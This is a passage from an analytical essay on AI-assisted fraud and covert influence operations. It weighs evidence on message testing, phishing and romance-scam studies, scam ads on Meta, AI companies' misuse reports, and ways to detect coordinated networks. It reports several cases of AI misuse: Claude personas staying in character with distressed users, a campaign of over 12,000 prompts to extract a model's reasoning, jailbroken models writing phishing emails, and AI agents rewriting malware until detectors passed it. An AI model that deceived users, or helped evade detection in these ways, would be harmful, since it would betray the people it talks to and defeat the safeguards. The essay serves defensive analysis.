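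Their conclusion that ads are easier to scale is more convincing. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered a dollar, but only 73 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote more than one message to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000. That is slightly more per person reached, and nobody has to agree to a conversation. Romance scammers have less trouble getting people to talk, because their victims want to.

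### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried to start such conversations by text message. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one service, Convos. A campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and events, and the AI agent sends voters a "starter text" and answers their replies. The company encourages campaigns to disclose the AI in that first message.

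CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with such agents, which can hold thousands of conversations a day. One campaign was Ace Parsi's. Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard. The agents record what voters care about, and some also try to change their minds.

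According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), campaigns use what bots learn about each voter to shape later messages. Some people in the industry expect this to be revolutionary, while others think political texts are annoying and that AI won't fix that.

A campaign can use these records to write a better message for everyone, for example about hospital closures if thousands of voters bring them up. It can also send each voter a message about her own concern. Hackenburg's results suggest that tailoring the message this way adds little persuasion once a conversation has started, but it might make her more likely to answer the next text. Either way, the campaign learns only about people who reply to its texts, and they are probably more political than those who don't.

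The conversations are also hard to supervise. If a bot holds 3,000 conversations a day and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all would take 100 hours a day. A campaign can approve the material it loads into the system, but the bot may add its own claims when it tries to persuade someone.

It is unclear whether the texts changed any votes, and a single campaign would struggle to find out. If 2 percent of the people who get a text have a real conversation, and this raises the candidate's support among them by 5 points, support among everyone texted rises by only 0.1 points. Detecting that would take about 3.9 million people in each group by the standard sample-size formula, which is several times the population of a congressional district.

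A more practical design would randomly assign people after they reply, half to a bot that persuades and half to one that only answers factual questions. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. The campaign would still have to poll people afterward, because it can't see how they voted.

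## Fraud that tests its messages at scale

A fraudster can tell which messages work by how much money he receives, whereas a campaign has to poll people to find out whether its chatbot changed their minds. He also has more messages to choose from, because he can promise anything, including things the river charity can't, such as that subscribers' gifts will come back doubled. His variants therefore probably differ more in effect, which makes testing more useful. In the earlier example with 100 variants, doubling the spread of true effects from 1 point to 2 would raise the winner's lead from 2.0 points to 4.7.

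Some scams give faster feedback than others. A fake shop can receive money minutes after a click, but a romance scammer may chat for months before the large payments come, so he can't run many rounds of tests that use those payments to measure success.

### The break-even sum

A scam covers its costs when

share of targets who pay = cost per target / average loss per victim

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) estimate the costs and returns of phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to open a link or hand over information. They assume a successful attack brings in $136, based on an industry estimate. Researching one person online and writing her an email took them about 34 minutes by hand, which would cost $3.10 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. Their software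 did the same work for about 4 cents, and sending an email cost another cent.

| Method | Cost per target | Payments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Personal email, researched and written by hand | $3.11 | 1 in 44 |
| Personal email, researched and written by software | $0.05 | 1 in 2,720 |
| Same email to everyone | $0.01 | 1 in 13,600 |

The last row leaves out the cost of writing the email, because half an hour's work spread over a million recipients costs almost nothing per person. Cheaper writing therefore hardly helps a fraudster who sends everyone the same text. Personal emails would cost him four cents more each, and they would cover that extra cost only if they brought in at least three more payments per 10,000 people. Generative AI makes a big difference mainly to scams that used to need a person's time for every target.

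Even those scams could be profitable before language models if victims lost enough money. Victims of investment scams lost more than $10,000 on average in 2025, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. A scammer could pay someone the Russian wage to spend 60 hours on each target, at a cost of $328, and break even if one target in 30 lost that much.

Mass fraud can be profitable even when very few recipients pay, but such low success rates make its messages hard to test. By the standard sample-size formula, distinguishing a message that gets 1 payment per 1,000 recipients from one that gets 1 per 2,000 takes about 47,000 recipients per variant. At five cents per recipient, each variant costs $2,350 to test, though a fraudster can profit from less certain results.

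### Automated phishing in 2024

Heiding and colleagues also tested their software on 101 people, mostly from universities, who had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers randomly split them into four groups. One got an ordinary scam email, which 12 percent clicked on. Another got an email written by human experts, which 54 percent clicked on. The software researched each person in the other two groups and wrote them individual emails. When it worked alone, 54 percent clicked, compared with 56 percent when a person could correct its work.

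The software found accurate and useful information about 88 percent of the people it researched. With about 25 people in each group, the software's true click rate could be almost 30 percentage points higher or lower than the human experts' rate. The participants were also expecting emails about their field, so the click rates in the study are probably far higher than a criminal would get.

The human experts had written one email, an invitation to join research projects in many disciplines, and sent it to their whole group. This single message, aimed at students and researchers, did as well as the software's separate messages for each person. People who got the software's emails cited personalization more often as a reason for trusting them (about 40 percent of responses, compared with 20 percent for the experts' email), but they were no more likely to click. This fits the earlier experiments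 in which tailored political messages did no better than good generic ones.

It also weakens the paper's claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. For that calculation, Heiding and colleagues counted half an hour of expert work, or about $2.75, for each recipient, although one email had served the whole group. Divided among 25 people, the cost is 11 cents each. The researchers reasonably argue that such an email wouldn't suit a large and varied audience, but a fraudster could write one for each of several audiences.

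The trial measured clicks, not payments, so the researchers assumed that clicks would lead to payments at the median rate for sales in ordinary marketing, 2.35 percent. At that rate, a fraudster who spent $16,120 building the software would break even after 10,213 targets. At 0.6 percent, the lowest rate they considered, the fraudster would need 54,123 targets.

They designed the software to learn from successful and unsuccessful emails. But the trial compared four fixed methods, so it did not test whether such learning would raise the click rate.

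Language models can also help recipients detect phishing. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 363 phishing emails, it flagged 97 percent of them. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is far too small to show how often it would flag legitimate mail in practice.

### The test on older volunteers

A year later, two of the same researchers worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people from two seniors' organizations in California. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the volunteers had agreed to a study about emails and received one to three messages each. Twelve of them (11 percent) clicked on a link. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

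Nobody in the study received a human-written email, so the result can't show whether AI made the messages more effective. The volunteers may also have been more careful than usual, because they knew about the study and got several messages within a few days.

The 11 percent is a share of people, while 4.5 percent of the 268 emails drew a click, about a twelfth of the rate in the earlier trial. At this click rate, and with the 2024 paper's other assumptions, including a minute of human work per email, a fraudster would about break even, with each email bringing in and costing about 14 cents. The large profits in the 2024 paper therefore depend on a click rate that may not hold outside a university.

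This experiment also nearly shows what message testing by a fraudster might look like. The journalists had the chatbots write several dozen emails and then picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people, according to MediaPost. They relied on their own judgment, without measuring anyone's response. Carrier Management (2025) reports that five of the nine drew clicks. A fraudster might drop the other four but would learn little from so small a test. If all nine had been equally effective and each had gone to 30 people, two or three would probably have drawn no clicks by chance.

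Heiding and Lermen warn that attackers could try hundreds of variations on small pilot groups within hours and then send the best ones to many more people. Attackers can write and send emails that fast, but a pilot group of 30 could reveal only very large differences between them. Distinguishing a click rate of 4.5 percent from one of 9 percent takes about 480 people per email.

### A week of chatting with a stranger

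Conversation is the most expensive part of many scams. In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends or courts a target online for weeks, then steers her toward a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the befriending.

The researchers told participants they would text with two strangers for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person and the other was software built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

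Of the 22 people who finished, 46 percent (ten people) installed the app at the model's request and 18 percent (four people) at the human's. Participants reported more trust in the model than in the human (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One called the conversation "almost addictive".

The trust result is stronger than the app result. Each participant dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on how many complied with only one of them. The difference is statistically significant in a standard exact test if all four participants who obeyed the human also obeyed the model (p = 0.03), but not if only three of them did (p = 0.07). The human also recommended a puzzle game while the model recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful.

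The human partners worked at a university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues therefore think these partners probably did worse than real scammers would. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and nobody was asked for money. The experiment shows that a model can keep up a friendly deception for a week and get some people to do a small favor, but not that it is better than a professional scammer at taking someone's savings.

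Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that researchers tested, probably because friendly, supportive messages contain nothing harmful when read on their own.

### Inside the scam compounds

The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers and many victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with targets or built trust with them. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

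All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their wording and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 percent described more experimental uses, such as having a model write a different version of the opening message for each target, or using libraries of successful prompts that managers distributed to workers.

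Such a library is a crude form of adaptive selection, because managers keep the prompts that seem to work and have everyone use them. But the interviews don't show how managers decided that a prompt was successful. They may have counted payments, or just trusted the workers who earned the most.

The compounds select people much more systematically than they select messages. Workers ask about a target's job, family and investments in the first conversations, and the team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, which saves weeks of work on someone who would never pay. This screening requires only one conversation per person and doesn't involve comparing message variants.

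None of the insiders reported a fully automated scam. They said trafficked labor was still cheaper than access to a model, though Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as prices fall.

### Scam ads on Meta

A fraudster who buys ads can leave part of the selection to the platform. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces November 2025 reporting by Reuters on internal Meta documents about such ads. According to one document from December 2024, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. According to another, these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

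Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and according to the documents, the company bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95 percent. Advertisers who score 90 percent can therefore stay, although nine in ten of them are fraudsters if the scores are accurate. The high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but it also gives fraudsters time to find out which of their ads work. According to one document, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it.

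Suspected fraudsters below the threshold have to pay more to win an ad auction. Suppose an ad view costs a fraudster 1 cent and each victim loses $136. If Meta doubles the price, he needs 1 payment in 6,800 views to break even, instead of 1 in 13,600. Weak scams would then lose money, while one that gets a payment from every 5,000 views would still make money. The penalty should reduce fraud, and Meta says scam reports declined in its tests. But the penalty also gives the remaining fraudsters a stronger reason to look for their best ad.

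The documents described by Reuters also say that people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because Meta delivers ads according to users' interests. This is the best-documented case of victims' responses affecting what they see next, and the fraudster doesn't have to run a test or know who clicked. But Meta's system was choosing among existing ads, and the documents don't show that it or anyone else used the clicks to write new ones, or how many of the ads AI had written.

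Meta's spokesman said the documents "present a selective view" of the company's work against fraud. He called an estimate that 10.1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods "rough and overly-inclusive". He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months.

A second Reuters investigation suggests that enforcement can greatly reduce banned advertising. Scams and other banned ads made up about 19 percent of Meta's advertising revenue from China in 2024. A special team cut this to 9 percent in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Meta says the team was always meant to be temporary.

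### The fake casinos on Threads

In 2026, Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* described accounts on Meta's app Threads that replied to popular posts with a fake news story claiming that the YouTuber MrBeast was giving away money through a website. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, linked the accounts to more than 10,000 fake cryptocurrency casinos. The casinos show visitors imaginary winnings, then encourage them to deposit real money. A similar network had spread through spam on Discord a year earlier (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

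Edwards told Engadget that "This network is a monster for A/B testing". Most posts show a fake page from The Times, a newer version imitates CNN, and the accompanying phrases and pictures vary too. But Edwards inferred the testing from what the accounts posted. Someone who copied old posts with small changes, or varied them to avoid removal, would produce much the same variety.

He also found Meta's tracking code on many of the newer sites. Advertisers use this code to measure what visitors do after they arrive, so the operators may be able to link deposits to their paid ads. This makes it more plausible that they test their messages, but doesn't prove it. The size of the operation is also uncertain. A handful of accounts got nearly a million views in 30 days, but many of the sites had very little traffic, and nobody knows how many people paid.

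### What AI companies have found

Unlike outsiders, AI companies can see which texts their models wrote. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and made users buy coins to keep chatting. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas run by Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and do other things that a chatbot couldn't.

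Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or 94 per user. At the Sonnet prices used earlier, and assuming Claude read 3,000 tokens and wrote 50 per message, the conversations would cost roughly 90 cents per person. The studio could therefore profit from people who spent just a few dollars, which would hardly be possible if it paid someone to write every message.

The studio also kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their match was human. It could have used this information to compare personas and drop the ones that made people suspicious, but Anthropic doesn't report that it did. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

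OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, nicknamed "Date Bait", that was probably run from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted those who clicked and sent them on through a tracking link with a promotional code. Staff then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last.

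The scammers also used ChatGPT to track the performance of their departments, one of which was called "Lead Generation", and to write daily reports on how much more money they might get from each victim. They therefore had most of what they needed to compare ads by the money they brought in, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did. It considers the targeted ads a key reason for the scam's reach, though it says more generally that AI-written content did not seem decisive in the operations it studied. The scammers' own messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

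In another scam from the same report, "False Witness", people posed as at least six law firms that recover stolen money. They asked for a fee or deposit from people who had already lost money to a scam. Knowing who has paid before is very useful to a fraudster, who can use it to choose targets without testing any messages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. OpenAI writes that such groups use whatever stories they think will work best. That may involve trial and error, but the report describes no systematic comparison of those stories.

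The table shows what the published evidence supports in each case.

| Case | AI wrote the text | Many variants ran | Responses steered what came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam compounds | Yes, at least in part | In some, for opening messages | Partly, through shared prompts |
| Scam ads on Meta | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, but only in who saw which ad |
| Fake casinos on Threads | Not shown | Yes | Inferred by a researcher |
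| Dating apps | Yes | Yes, as personas | Not shown |
| "Date Bait" | Yes | Not shown | Performance tracked, use unknown |
| "False Witness" | Yes | Several fake firms | Not shown |
| Poipet network | Yes | Several kinds of scam | Not shown |

The gaps in the last column may reflect missing evidence rather than a lack of testing, since usually only the scammers could connect how a message was written with how people responded. An AI company can read what its model wrote but usually can't see who paid. A platform has data on clicks but may not know who wrote the ad.

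The clearest test of variants in Anthropic's report targeted a language model instead of people. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's abilities tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The lab could test quickly because each attempt produced an immediate answer, and it didn't need thousands of new people for every variant.

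### What the loss figures count

Americans reported $20.877 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 attributes $8.6 billion of this to investment fraud and $929 million to romance and similar scams. Its report for that year, IC3 (2026), is the first in the series with a section on AI. The report includes 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of the total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. People over 60 lost $352 million of the AI-related amount, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans.

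The FTC, which collects its own reports, recorded about $16 billion in fraud losses for 2025, about 25 percent more than the year before. Its database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice. Both totals also leave out unreported losses. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* called reported losses just a fraction of the real ones and attributed part of the increase to more people losing $100,000 or more.

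The 4 percent covers only cases the FBI identified from complainants' statements and keywords, as it told The Register in a comment relayed by Shadow AI Watch, so it does not measure AI's actual share of fraud. A victim may recognize a cloned voice or a fake video, but she is unlikely to know that a model translated the messages from her supposed boyfriend. If most scam compounds use ChatGPT every day, as the interviews suggest, AI must have played some part in a much larger share of losses. Keywords can also wrongly include cases, such as a complaint about a fake investment in an AI company.

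The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are the FBI's scaled up about seven times, which adjusts for people who never reported a loss but not for those who reported one without noticing the AI.

Even a complete count of scams that used AI would not show how much more money scammers stole because of it. A scam compound that now translates its messages with ChatGPT may have stolen from similar people before, using a human translator. Estimating what AI added would require comparing similar scams with and without it. Estimating the effect of message testing would also require knowing which scammers used victims' responses to choose their next message. Victims don't have that information, so they can't report it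 on complaint forms.

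## Detecting coordinated variants and covert networks

Fraud victims and people who see covert propaganda can't tell whether the sender tested the message. To learn whether propagandists test their messages, investigators have to find the propagandists and then work out what they did with the responses.

### Could AI swarms run millions of tests?

The best-known warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026). It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. With enough feedback, such swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed.

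This is a projection. The researchers compare it with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI can remove the limits on cost and speed that held back operations run by people.

However quickly AI writes message variants, audience size limits how many a propagandist can usefully test. By the standard sample-size formula, distinguishing a click rate of 1.0 percent from one of 1.2 percent takes about 43,000 views per variant, so a million such tests would need 86 billion views. A propagandist, like a shop, can benefit from less certain results, but even with only 1,000 views per variant, a million tests would need 2 billion views, and most of the winners would win by chance.

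*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how swarm-like an operation is rather than classify it as a swarm or not. Many operations mix software with human strategists, editors and influencers.

### The GoLaxy documents

The most detailed evidence about a company selling such services is a leak of 399 pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes an analysis of the documents by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GoLaxy's "GoPro" system monitors political events and public mood, identifies targets, writes content, and distributes it through hundreds of bot accounts that imitate people. It can also rewrite a draft in several styles. The company claims that in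 Hong Kong it narrowed 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key people.

A system like this has most of what message testing requires, but the published descriptions don't show GoLaxy comparing variants by people's responses and distributing the most effective ones. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the documents don't make clear how effective the company's campaigns were, or whether it used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically. GoLaxy denied building a bot network and called the newspaper's information "misinformation".

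Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt University researchers who made the documents public, consider such propaganda already operational. Benson told The Record, in *The GoLaxy papers*, that the adaptability of the fake personas "really blew" him away. Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious in *Outsourcing Influence*, reporting that the accounts identified so far are at an early stage, that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, and that most systems in the industry depend on human operators.

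Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. Two of them had GoLaxy engineers among their followers or friends. The small number fits Ohlberg's reading better, although investigators would also find few accounts if GoLaxy hid them well.

### What AI companies have caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (a single community on one platform) to Category Six. One operation supplied Russian state media, which already had an audience. Seven of the other eight were in Category Three or below. The eighth, a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, reached Category Four by broadcasting its content daily on a local radio station. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement.

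One operation did measure responses, but they were mostly fake. A Turkish company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X and voter data for all 222 constituencies. Its dashboards tracked the likes and views those accounts generated. Operators could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million. A sender who used these numbers to choose messages would be measuring only the activity of their own bots.

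Other operations seem poorly designed for learning. In Bangladesh, one person's software wrote fake news in fixed batches and scheduled videos a month ahead, which left little room to react to viewers. In a 2025 case, Anthropic found an operation using Claude to decide whether more than 100 bot accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore others' posts. The operation reached tens of thousands of real accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The bots reacted to posts according to the political goals of the operation's clients, which by itself isn't adaptive selection.

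OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the closest thing to planned testing. The operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese company with government clients, posed as Americans and blamed data centers for high electricity bills. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, one of which proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with ads, supported by "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". This shows they wanted to test messages, but OpenAI reports no test results and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

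Even a somewhat larger network has few people to test on. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation with about a dozen Telegram channels, most of which had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. If every follower saw one test message, the operation would get 120,000 to 240,000 views, enough for two to five variants at 43,000 views each. The channels also focused on five countries, so a message that worked in one might fail in another.

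None of these cases involved anywhere near millions of tests. They may not be representative, though, because AI companies often catch operations that are still being built and have no audience yet. The most successful networks may also remain undetected.

### From matching words to matching meaning

The simplest way to find a covert network is to look for accounts that post the same text. Software can cut every post into overlapping runs of three words and count how many runs two posts share. This works well on copies, but if a language model turns "The council has let our river die" into "Councillors looked away while the water turned black", the two posts share no runs. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulation of Telegram discussions for testing detectors, explains that language models remove much of the overlap at no cost, because every message can be a new paraphrase or a translation.

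Software can match meanings instead. A model converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then groups posts with similar lists. This can link the two sentences about the river, even if one is in Swahili.

Meaning-based matching also links real people who agree with each other. After a chemical spill, thousands of anglers may post the same complaint within hours. A stricter threshold would link fewer of them but miss more of the network. If a sender tests 20 different arguments, the method may put them in 20 different groups. One network in Anthropic's report, run by the French advertising agency LKM Company, rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The method is therefore better at detecting rewordings than the varied arguments that are most useful to test.

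*TeleTwin* is designed in part to measure how much hidden coordination this method recovers. Researchers use simulations for this because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts on a real platform, and without one they can't count the accounts a detector missed. In a simulation they know which accounts are fake, but those accounts behave only as the researchers expect propagandists to behave.

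Detecting AI-written text is no substitute for detecting coordination. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognized such text with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, about as well as guessing, and describes automated detectors as unreliable on short or deliberately disguised texts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) notes that heavy users of social media are not necessarily better at spotting bots and may be overconfident.

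Even a perfect detector would show only that a model wrote the text, and models also write many honest ads and translations. An operator in Kenya used Claude to write batches of 50 political tweets that looked like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template to advertise shops.

### Why accurate detectors accuse real people

Suppose a million accounts discuss an election and 1,000 of them belong to a covert network. A detector based on meaning catches 90 percent of the network and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These rates are hypothetical, and probably generous. The detector flags 900 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones, so about 11 of every 12 accounts it flags belong to real people.

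The platform also checks whether a flagged account shares a device or payment card with another flagged account. Suppose 80 percent of the fake accounts do, and 0.1 percent of the real ones.

| Evidence required | Fake accounts flagged | Real accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Similar meaning and a shared device or card | 720 | 10 | 99% |

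The second check misses 180 fake accounts but clears almost all the real ones that were wrongly flagged. It works less well if real people who agree with each other also share equipment, as families and campaign offices do. If 5 percent of the wrongly flagged accounts shared a device or card, about 500 of them would still be flagged, and only 59 percent of the flags would be correct.

A detector's false alarm rate therefore matters at least as much as the share of fakes it catches, and measuring that rate takes many real examples. In the phishing study, Claude flagged none of 18 legitimate messages, but a detector with a false alarm rate of 15 percent could produce the same result.

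### Signals outside the text

The French network shows how useful other signals can be. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. But the operators had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites behind a single deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to one account. More than 250 accounts commented on the articles, and most of them were created in June and July 2025. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adapted to each region.

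These signals are harder to vary than words. At the prices used earlier, 10,000 new texts cost about $21, but a believable account needs its own phone number, internet address and history of ordinary posts. The GoLaxy documents describe creating such accounts as a bottleneck. According to Ohlberg, detection by Western platforms forced the company to move from bulk automation to imitating human behavior, with each persona posting from one device and a stable internet address, within one time zone. These accounts are harder to find, but running a large network of them takes more work.

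A patient sender can disguise some of these signals too. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted the intervals between their posts and copied the language of real communities. Some detectors therefore record everything an account does as a sequence (post, repost, pause, reply) and look for repeated patterns. Others combine the text of posts with a map of who interacts with whom. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that look for accounts that post at the same times and use similar AI-written language.

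Senders can also use adaptive selection to avoid detection, by learning from which accounts get deleted. Deletions are easier to observe than changes of opinion. Russian hackers in Anthropic's report already did something similar with malware. Their AI agents checked whether security products detected it and rewrote it until it passed. Schroeder and colleagues expect the same arms race over swarms, so they want detection to make covert operations more expensive but don't expect it to stop all of them.

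### The trace that testing leaves

Testing can leave a recognizable pattern. Suppose a sender launches 40 ads on Monday with a budget of $20 each. By Wednesday he has stopped 36. On Thursday he spends $5,000 on the ad that drew the strongest response, and on Friday he launches 20 new ads that resemble it. Someone with the full records would see that many variants started together, most stopped early, and those with the strongest responses got more money and were imitated in new ads.

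The river charity's tests would produce the same pattern, so it isn't evidence of manipulation. The pattern becomes suspicious when the variants come from senders who claim to be unconnected. If the same 40 ads came from 25 supposedly independent citizens' groups, and 23 of them stopped advertising on the day the other two adopted the winning argument, the groups would probably have a common organizer.

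Other processes can produce a similar pattern. Meta's delivery algorithm concentrates traffic on a few ads even if the advertiser never planned a test. Most ordinary posts also get little attention while a few spread widely. Moderators may also have removed some of the variants that disappeared. The sender's behavior after the responses come in is therefore the most informative part of the trace. A careful sender can obscure even this behavior by launching variants on different days from unconnected accounts, but this slows the test and requires more accounts.

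A platform has the best view of a message test because it records when each variant started, how people responded, and when the sender stopped it. An AI company may see a request for 40 variants and, a few days later, one for 20 more like number 17, but it usually can't see how people responded in between. Senders who use email or private chats leave no public record of the test.

The detection research described above works mainly with wording, meaning, timing and interactions. Before removing accounts because of a testing pattern, a platform would need to know how many covert tests the pattern identifies and how many honest advertisers it flags. Honest advertisers test ads every day, so the platform would probably flag a very large number of them unless it also required evidence that supposedly separate accounts were connected.

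### Ads from senders Meta already knew

Better detectors don't help if a platform fails to act on information it already has. In September 2026, the publication Indicator reported finding at least 11,336 ads on Meta's platforms since February for websites that use AI to undress people in photos. At least 5,909 of them, or 52 percent, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. Meta could have found these ads by checking new ads against a list of those domains and publishers, without analyzing the ads' wording or pictures.

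Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of the ads and took no action on 1,616. But a removed ad may already have reached its audience, and a sender testing variants may already have learned from it. The sample also would not include ads that Meta blocked before they ran, so 85.7 percent is not its overall success rate. Meta responded that criminals were adapting their tactics and that it would review the ads. Changing tactics may explain some of the other 48 percent, but they are a poor explanation for ads that led to domains already reported to the company.

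Repeat advertisers can operate on a large scale. Meta sued the maker of the app CrushAI in June 2025, after the company had run more than 87,000 ads across at least 135 Facebook pages, or about 640 ads per page. Meta said it had been acting against this advertiser since 2023, according to The Next Web (2026). Removing ads or pages one at a time therefore does little unless the platform also stops the advertiser behind them.

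Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, told Indicator that Meta has the technology to stop such ads before they run but would lose revenue if it did. The audit shows that enforcement was the missing step for about half of these ads, but it can't establish Meta's motive.

### What recipients and researchers can see

Someone who receives a single message can't tell whether it is one of 40 variants. Recipients can learn more by pooling their copies, as ProPublica's readers did with the Obama campaign's emails. If a sender uses 40 variants equally often, ten recipients who compare copies will find about nine different ones on average. They still won't know which variant performed best or whether there was a test at all. Chatbot conversations all differ even without a test, so differences between them reveal even less.

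Researchers can use an ad library, a platform's public archive of ads, to compare many variants and sometimes identify the company behind them. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project used disclosures in Meta's library to connect ads to a company called GatherOne. But such disclosures can be false. In an earlier investigation, Indicator found that advertisers in the EU could easily enter fake or nonsense names, while the disclosures for Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate. Ad libraries also leave out emails, texts and private chats. They don't show how each viewer responded, so researchers can't check whether the sender kept the variants that worked.

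AI companies can see the messages written with their own models, but one company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI found that operators may use different companies' models at different stages. Sharing information can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform. It found the Central African Republic operation after a tip from outside investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization.

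## Platform rules and laws that weaken adaptive selection

A platform can make message testing less useful without knowing who is doing it, whereas investigators need a lot of evidence to expose a covert network. The platform can make accounts harder to get, limit how many people see a new advertiser's messages, or tell advertisers less about how people responded. AI companies can close the accounts of people who misuse their models to write message variants. Laws in several countries now require some of these measures.

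### What a sender loses with less feedback

The formula for the winner's gain shows how much such limits matter. In the earlier example, a campaign tested 100 variants on 100,000 people and gained about 2.0 points by picking the best one. Now suppose it can measure only 10,000 responses, or 100 per variant. The typical error rises from 0.79 to 2.5 points, and the gain falls to

2.51 × 1² / √(1² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.9 points

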